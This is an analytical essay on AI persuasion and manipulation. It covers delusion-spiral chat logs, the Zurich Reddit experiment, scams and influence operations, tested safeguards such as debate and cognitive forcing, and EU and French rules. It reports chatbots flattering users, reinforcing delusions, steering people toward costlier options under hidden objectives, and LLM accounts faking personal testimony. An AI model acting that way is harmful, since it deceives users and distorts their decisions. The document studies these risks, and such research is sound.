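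These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user is to fall into a delusional spiral. Every participant had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the share of deluded users in the sample would be 100% however common or rare such spirals are. To estimate the risk, researchers would need to know how many people used the same chatbots without coming to harm.

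The sample also lacks a comparison group. If chatbots flatter everyone in 70% of their messages, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm. Jared Moore, who led the study, is suitably careful in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), where he says chatbots "encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

The logs are still valuable because no ethics committee would let researchers produce such cases deliberately. They cover months of exposure to the same chatbot, while the persuasion experiments lasted minutes. They also show that severe harm can develop without a hidden objective or an attacker.

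### Do people stay in control of consequential work?

Anthropic's researchers used the company's own models to study its own product. In spring 2026, the company let three outside groups use the same privacy-preserving tool, and it published their early results in August. Anthropic says it could review the findings for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude, but couldn't stop the groups from publishing inconvenient results.

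*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford paper, examines about 250,000 conversations. It reports that 56% of those it could assess involved consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people keep such work for themselves. Legal and financial questions were especially likely to be consequential. In 72% of conversations the human led and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word.

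The two averages don't establish that people stay in charge when the stakes are high. If 56% of conversations were consequential and people led 72% of the same set, at least 56 + 72 − 100 = 28% would be both. People would then lead in anywhere from half to all of the consequential conversations. The breakdown by stakes matters because people may lead confidently when they edit an email and less so when they ask about a contract.

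A person can also lead a conversation and still be influenced a lot by the AI. In the experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues, most sessions would probably count as human-led, although the agent largely determined the analysts' choices of method. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. The analysts' choices of method could easily be mistaken for details of execution.

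The outside groups saw only categories and percentages. They tested the wording of their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Nobody could read the conversations to correct those categories. The samples also left out business customers, as Anthropic notes in an appendix, so they miss many of the workplaces where professionals use an AI system's advice to make decisions.

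A group at Oxford is using the same tool to study users' feelings. In early results, people pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed, and were more positive where Claude was warm. These findings fit the high ratings for conversations where Claude agreed too much.

### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure deliberate persuasion outside the laboratory, on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. For about four months, until early 2025, accounts run with language models posted more than 1,700 comments there. The forum's members didn't know about the experiment until the moderators told them in April 2025.

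The accounts used invented identities that suited the argument, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. According to a draft of the results, the accounts earned deltas at three to six times the human rate.

Nobody in the forum had consented, and its rules required members to disclose AI-written comments. The researchers argued that the experiment would not have worked if people had known about it. Many experiments depend on withholding information, but researchers normally obtain consent to take part and explain the deception afterwards. Some members were discussing painful subjects with a stranger who claimed a trauma that had never happened. After the protests, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning,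 and the team decided not to publish.

The draft is weak evidence, even ignoring how the team obtained it. The result doesn't separate the effect of good arguments from that of false personal testimony, which is manipulation by the definitions used here. A delta also records what someone says in public, not what they believe a month later. People who go to a forum to have their minds changed are presumably easier to persuade than most.

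### Fraud and influence operations

Several AI companies have described criminals using AI in scams that depend on two-way conversation. In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 monthly users, that supplied AI tools for romance scams. The bot advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence that was useful for replying to victims. In June 2025, OpenAI described a job scam, apparently run from Cambodia, whose operators used ChatGPT to write and translate messages offering high pay for trivial online tasks.

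In April 2025, Anthropic described a political influence-for-hire service that ran more than 100 social media accounts. The service used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post, based on the account's invented personality. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral.

These cases show that people use language models for deception, but not that the models make it more successful. Romance scams worked long before chatbots, and none of these reports compares victims of AI-written messages with victims of human-written ones. Scammers probably benefit most clearly in cost and language, since one scammer can now write to many victims in languages the scammer doesn't speak. The companies also report only the operations they caught. More skilful ones may have escaped notice, so the known operations'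 failure to attract an audience is only weak evidence that the others failed too.

### The case for doubting a large effect

Simon accepts that AI systems can persuade people in experiments, but argues that persuading them elsewhere is harder. Outside an experiment, the persuader must first reach people and get their attention, while rivals try to persuade the same people. Participants paid to finish a conversation may also be much more attentive than people who can close the window.

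The arithmetic of an election campaign supports this argument. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and it moves them by 10 points. The average shift across all voters is 0.2 points. If a rival's chatbot is just as persuasive and reaches another 2%, the average shift is zero. Any shift that remains will also fade, as the effects did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

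Simon also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional campaign methods. The saving is limited because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a campaign would have to pay even if the model were free.

The best reply is that chatbots already have people's attention. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and they come with their own questions. The client with the two funds asked the adviser herself, so no advertisement was needed to make her think about funds. Competition is also weaker, because the provider of the cheap fund isn't in the conversation to object. At this scale, even rare problems can affect many people. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of those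 conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

But this reply doesn't apply to outside campaigners, who can't easily get into someone else's conversation with ChatGPT. The company that runs the chatbot can influence its users, as can anyone it lets pay for influence and any intruder who gets past its security. Simon's doubts are therefore convincing for political campaigns that have to find their own audience, but much less so for advice that people ask for.

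It is harder to say whether the measured effects would shrink in daily life, where people can check what they read but may also have trusted the same chatbot for months. The effects of political arguments that people didn't ask for seem likely to shrink, but there is less reason to expect this when someone asks for advice because they don't know the answer.

### Which disagreements could better data settle?

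Several of these disputes persist mainly because nobody has linked conversations to what happened afterwards:

- **How many people are affected?** A company could count affected users instead of conversations, without revealing who they are. That would show whether the severe cases come from a small group.
- **Do people act on the advice?** Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis tool covers only what happens within conversations, and has built an automated interviewer to ask people how they use Claude's answers. Interviews depend on people noticing and remembering Claude's influence, though, so records of purchases or decisions, shared with consent, would be better evidence.
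- **Do laboratory effects shrink?** Users who have agreed to take part could receive different versions of an answer at random, for example with or without the best case for the alternative. Researchers could then compare what they chose a month later. Nobody would have to lie to them, as the Zurich team did.
- **Do chatbots cause delusions or attract people who already have them?** Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases. Following users from before their first symptoms would help more, but needs a very large sample if such cases are rare.
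- **How often is ordinary advice wrong?** Experts could check a sample of answers about fund fees or drug doses against the facts, which a classifier reading for tone can't do.

More data would not settle how much deference is too much. A woman may let a chatbot write every message to her partner, like the results and never regret it. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser isn't harmful in itself, but their scale would probably flag her conversations. People who agree on all the facts of her case could still disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

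## Tests of safeguards, and the rules that apply

Researchers have tested some protections against bad AI advice with human participants, while others are still only proposals. A protection can act on the model that writes the advice, the interface that displays it, the user, or the institution that builds or runs the system.

| Where it acts | Tested on people | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | An instruction to be accurate | Extra caution on hard questions |
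| **Interface** | AI labels, warnings, shorter and slower replies, answering first, a second AI that argues the other side | A fixed set of explanation formats, checked citations |
| **User** | A correction after the conversation | Teaching about AI from primary school |
| **Institution** | – | Independent evaluation before release, a ban on hidden advertising |

Most of the safeguards in this table take up the user's time or make good advice less convincing, whereas a software patch or a new password is usually little trouble for the user. A trial of these safeguards therefore has to measure what happens when the AI system is right as well as when it is wrong.

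### Labels and warnings

One simple safeguard is a label saying that an AI system wrote the text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans each read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. About 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

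The word "expert" may have made the AI label sound like a recommendation, and a plainer label might work slightly better. But people who read "written by AI" still don't know whether the text is wrong or whose interests it serves. The client with the two funds, for example, already knows her adviser is an AI system, so she would learn nothing new from the label.

A warning that the AI system may be wrong is more relevant to her. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) reports an experiment with 400 people that compared such a warning with two other measures. One highlighted uncertain parts of the answer, and the other gave the model's reasoning without its conclusion. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures. They answered each question alone, read the model's advice and then answered again.

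The measures reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. A general warning, like a hedge on every answer, does not indicate which answers are wrong.

A warning at the start of a conversation may also wear off. Fan and colleagues found that participants' trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it, with little carryover from earlier questions. Repeatedly noticing bad explanations gradually lowered trust, and a run of good ones restored it. If warnings work the same way, one that a client read in January will no longer affect her when she asks about funds in March, and she will soon stop noticing one that appears under every answer.

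### Answering before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, using cognitive forcing, a method from medicine that interrupts a doctor's quick judgment to make the doctor reason. From pictures of meals, their 199 participants chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion at once, with an explanation or a statement of uncertainty, and a control group had no AI.

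Taken together, the three forcing designs reduced overreliance more than the ordinary explanations did, though people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction would probably remove the safeguard.

Professionals may also reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine X-rays with an AI tool. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, while others recorded their own provisional findings first. Those who recorded their own first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion when they disagreed with it. They took no longer to complete the task.

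Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the adviser is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that it is right in 900 of 1,000 decisions between two options. A safeguard lowers the share of wrong advice that people follow from 60% to 45%, and the share of right advice that they follow from 85% to 80%:

- wrong decisions avoided: 100 × 0.15 = 15
- right decisions lost: 900 × 0.05 = 45

The safeguard cuts overreliance by a quarter but causes 30 more wrong decisions than it prevents. When an adviser is right nine times in ten, a safeguard increases the number of good decisions only if it lowers the rate of following wrong advice by more than nine times as much as it lowers the rate of following right advice. This becomes harder for a crude safeguard to achieve as AI advisers improve. Such a safeguard may still be worthwhile where errors are especially serious, or where an attacker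 has chosen which answers are wrong.

Answering first is also no guarantee against influence, as the analysts who switched methods in Anthropic's experiment showed.

### A second AI on the other side

If people tend to accept the only argument they hear, one possible safeguard is to show them opposing arguments. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Participants answered questions about a story they were not allowed to read. Two language models could read it, and one argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The models could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Participants were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. They also did better with a debate than with a single model that might be arguing for either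 answer.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead of the plots of short stories the judges hadn't read. People are more likely to have strong feelings about such claims, and the study deliberately recruited some judges with sceptical views. Debate improved judges' accuracy by 4–10% compared with a single adviser. On COVID-19 claims, accuracy improved by as much as 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs and by about 5% for sceptics.

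These are the most encouraging results for any safeguard here, because debate helped people tell right answers from wrong ones instead of just lowering their trust in both. But the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because a lone adviser assigned to argue for a wrong answer is much worse than an ordinary chatbot, which is usually right. When the first answer is right, the second AI has to make the best case it can for a wrong one, and chatbots have raised belief in conspiracy theories by doing that. Reading both sides also takes longer, and people who already find one long answer about a fund tiring may not want to read two.

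The second adviser would help the client if it mentioned the fees, but it would do that only if it had the right fee schedule. Running the same model twice on the same faulty data would therefore not help her much.

### Proposals for explanations

Fan and colleagues propose safeguards for the explanation itself. A system could allow only certain explanation formats, check citations before showing them, and take extra care on hard tasks, where participants in their experiment trusted wrong answers most. They present these measures as ideas to test and did not include any in the experiment.

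Limiting the formats is difficult because it is unclear which ones to allow. Neutral prose with citations was the attacker's best framing, even though it seems the obvious format to allow. Fixed templates can also mislead. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Lakkaraju in which template-based explanations of an older kind of model misled experts.

Checking citations would at least remove invented ones. Suppose a healthy man of 75 asks a chatbot whether he should take aspirin to prevent a first heart attack. The chatbot recommends it and cites the Physicians' Health Study, a trial of about 22,000 American male doctors published in 1989, in which the aspirin group had 44% fewer heart attacks. A checking program could work in three steps:

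1. It looks for the study in a medical database and finds it. An invented study would fail here.
2. It compares the chatbot's claim with the text of the study. The 44% is correct.
3. It compares the patient with the participants, who were men aged 40 to 84. He fits.

The answer passes every check and is still bad advice. It leaves out ASPREE, a trial of about 19,000 healthy older people published in 2018, in which daily low-dose aspirin did not significantly reduce cardiovascular disease but did increase major bleeding. The 44% also looks less impressive as a number of people:

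- heart attacks in the 1989 trial: from 4.4 to 2.5 per 1,000 people a year, or 1.9 fewer
- major bleeding in ASPREE: from 6.2 to 8.6 per 1,000 people a year, or 2.4 more

Since 2022, the US Preventive Services Task Force has advised people aged 60 or over not to start taking aspirin for this purpose. The chatbot may have left out the later trial by accident or because an aspirin seller told it to. The citation check gives the same result in both cases, because every sentence is true.

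A fourth step could search for evidence against the recommendation. That would catch this omission, but the program would then have to judge which studies matter and how much, which is the medical question the man asked. An opposing adviser with access to the same database might do it better. The green tick beside a citation means only that the source exists and contains the claim, although readers may well take it as approval of the whole answer.

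### What developers test for

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would require stronger protections. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm would be reasonably likely to result. The company described this threshold as exploratory.

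In describing their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues explain the methods behind the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, the document released with the model. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Gemini did change some beliefs and choices, so the conclusion depends on how much change counts as substantial and how much harm counts as severe, and the definition gives no number for either.

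Developers could test a model more cheaply by counting the manipulative tactics in its replies, without recruiting participants. Akbulut and colleagues explain that this could work before release if the tactics reliably predicted changes in people, but they found no consistent link. They also doubt tests that replace the human with a simulated user, since manipulation succeeds only if a real person changes their mind. That leaves developers with experiments on thousands of people, which are hard to repeat for every new version of a model.

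OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion from low to critical, and OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 medium. OpenAI said it would instead deal with the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

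The revised framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits that definition badly because it usually does a little harm to each of many people, which is a reasonable argument for handling it elsewhere. But with a threshold, a company commits to measuring something before release and acting on the result, while an investigation of misuse begins after people have started using the model. Neither company designed its threshold to catch an adviser that mixes up two fees.

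### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Its first prohibition covers an AI system only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
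3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a purposefully deceptive technique.

If the client's adviser promotes the expensive fund because its operator earns a secret commission, the first three conditions are probably met. The fourth depends on how much she invests and for how long. Suppose she invests €50,000 and the shares grow by 5% a year before fees:

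- cheap fund after 30 years: 50,000 × 1.049³⁰ ≈ €210,000
- expensive fund after 30 years: 50,000 × 1.041³⁰ ≈ €167,000

She ends up about €43,000 poorer, which many people would call significant. If she notices after a year, she has lost about €400, even though the operator did the same thing in both cases.

An honest error normally doesn't meet the first condition. The adviser that mixes up the fees may distort the client's decision just as much, but nobody chose a deceptive technique. The words "aim or effect" in the second condition don't change this, because they describe the distortion, not the technique. The outcome is less clear when training has rewarded a model for misleading answers that nobody asked for. The act's introductory text says that a company need not intend the significant harm, but a lawyer could still dispute whether the technique was purposeful. Rules on financial advice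 might help the client more than Article 5 does.

The harm condition is also hard to test in experiments. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically cause participants serious harm, so they measure small changes in belief and small losses instead. Akbulut and colleagues also count manipulation as a harm in itself, because it undermines a person's reasoning even when the attempt fails, but the prohibition doesn't. A regulator would have to argue from small laboratory losses to large real ones, or wait until people had been harmed.

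The act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. This disclosure is useful for other reasons, but the label experiment suggests it won't make the system much less persuasive.

In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that follow its safety chapter must assess every such model for harmful manipulation and three other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control over the model. They have to evaluate the model, decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, reduce the risk where necessary and report to the EU's AI Office.

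The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, both of which fit the experiments with hidden objectives. A case with a single client and two funds is too small, but a chatbot that steers millions of clients might qualify. The definition also excludes honest error, because it isn't strategic.

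### The French proposals

On 10 November 2026, a commission of nine experts gave President Emmanuel Macron a report on the risks of generative AI to the public. The minister for AI and digital affairs had asked France's AI and Digital Council in February to set up the commission, which held 55 hearings. According to the council's summary, *Protéger sans empêcher*, the 18 recommendations are based on the principle that users and the people around them should not bear the burden of protection. The experiments give this principle some support, since warnings did little to help people tell good advice from bad.

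In their report, Benyamina, Gaillard and colleagues consider existing law partial and ill-suited to the vulnerabilities that generative AI creates. They want independent experts to assess consumer systems before release. According to KultureGeek's *Une commission veut encadrer les chatbots IA en France*, companies would have to show that their models don't exploit users' vulnerabilities, with further checks after release and whenever a model changes substantially. This would reverse the position under Article 5, where a regulator has to show harm, and would require an agreed test.

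The commission wants chatbots to be designed with strict limits on flattery and excessively human-like behaviour, so that companies can't exploit psychological weaknesses for profit, according to Xinhua's *France : des experts recommandent de mieux encadrer l'IA générative* (2026). ABC Color's *Usar chatbots para redactar podría reducir un 55% las facultades cognitivas* (2026) describes a ban on interfaces that simulate empathy, guilt or jealousy to create attachment or commercial dependence. The law would treat such interfaces as an unfair commercial practice. KultureGeek describes a milder rule, under which simulated emotions and excessive flattery would be off by default. Many users who rate agreeable conversations highly would presumably turn those features back on.

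These limits address the problem in Claude's records, where the model most often misled people by agreeing with them. They would do less about hidden objectives, since the advisers in those experiments steered people without guilt trips or flattery. The commercial recommendations are more relevant there. The commission would ban disguised advertising in chatbots' answers and require clear labels on commercially influenced content. The ban would cover the client's adviser if its operator earned a secret commission. Labels appear to be a weaker protection, since people in some experiments followed advisers whose commercial interest they knew about.

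Users would also be able to see what a chatbot has inferred about their health, politics or finances, contest it and refuse its commercial use. That could limit upselling like that of the models that chose more expensive flights for people who seemed wealthy, but only for users who check what has been inferred. The proposed access to companies' data would be more useful to outside researchers. Boursorama's *IA générative : des experts appellent Macron à mieux protéger les utilisateurs* (2026) lists data on training, use and monetisation, which could help researchers estimate how often people act on bad advice.

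ABC Color quotes the report as calling generative AI 50% more persuasive than a press article. This figure may come from the *Science* study, where a conversation with GPT-4.5 was about 52% more persuasive than a written message (3.6 points on top of 6.9). GPT-4.5 also wrote that message, so if the study is the source, the figure compares two ways of using AI rather than AI with a press article.

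The recommendations would need new French legislation and coordination with the rest of the EU to take effect. A non-binding charter on young users, published the same day, already has the support of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Boursorama's *IA générative : une charte pour protéger les plus jeunes* (2026). Its signatories promise a high level of safety and privacy by default, products suited to children's stage of development, and a programme of independent research.
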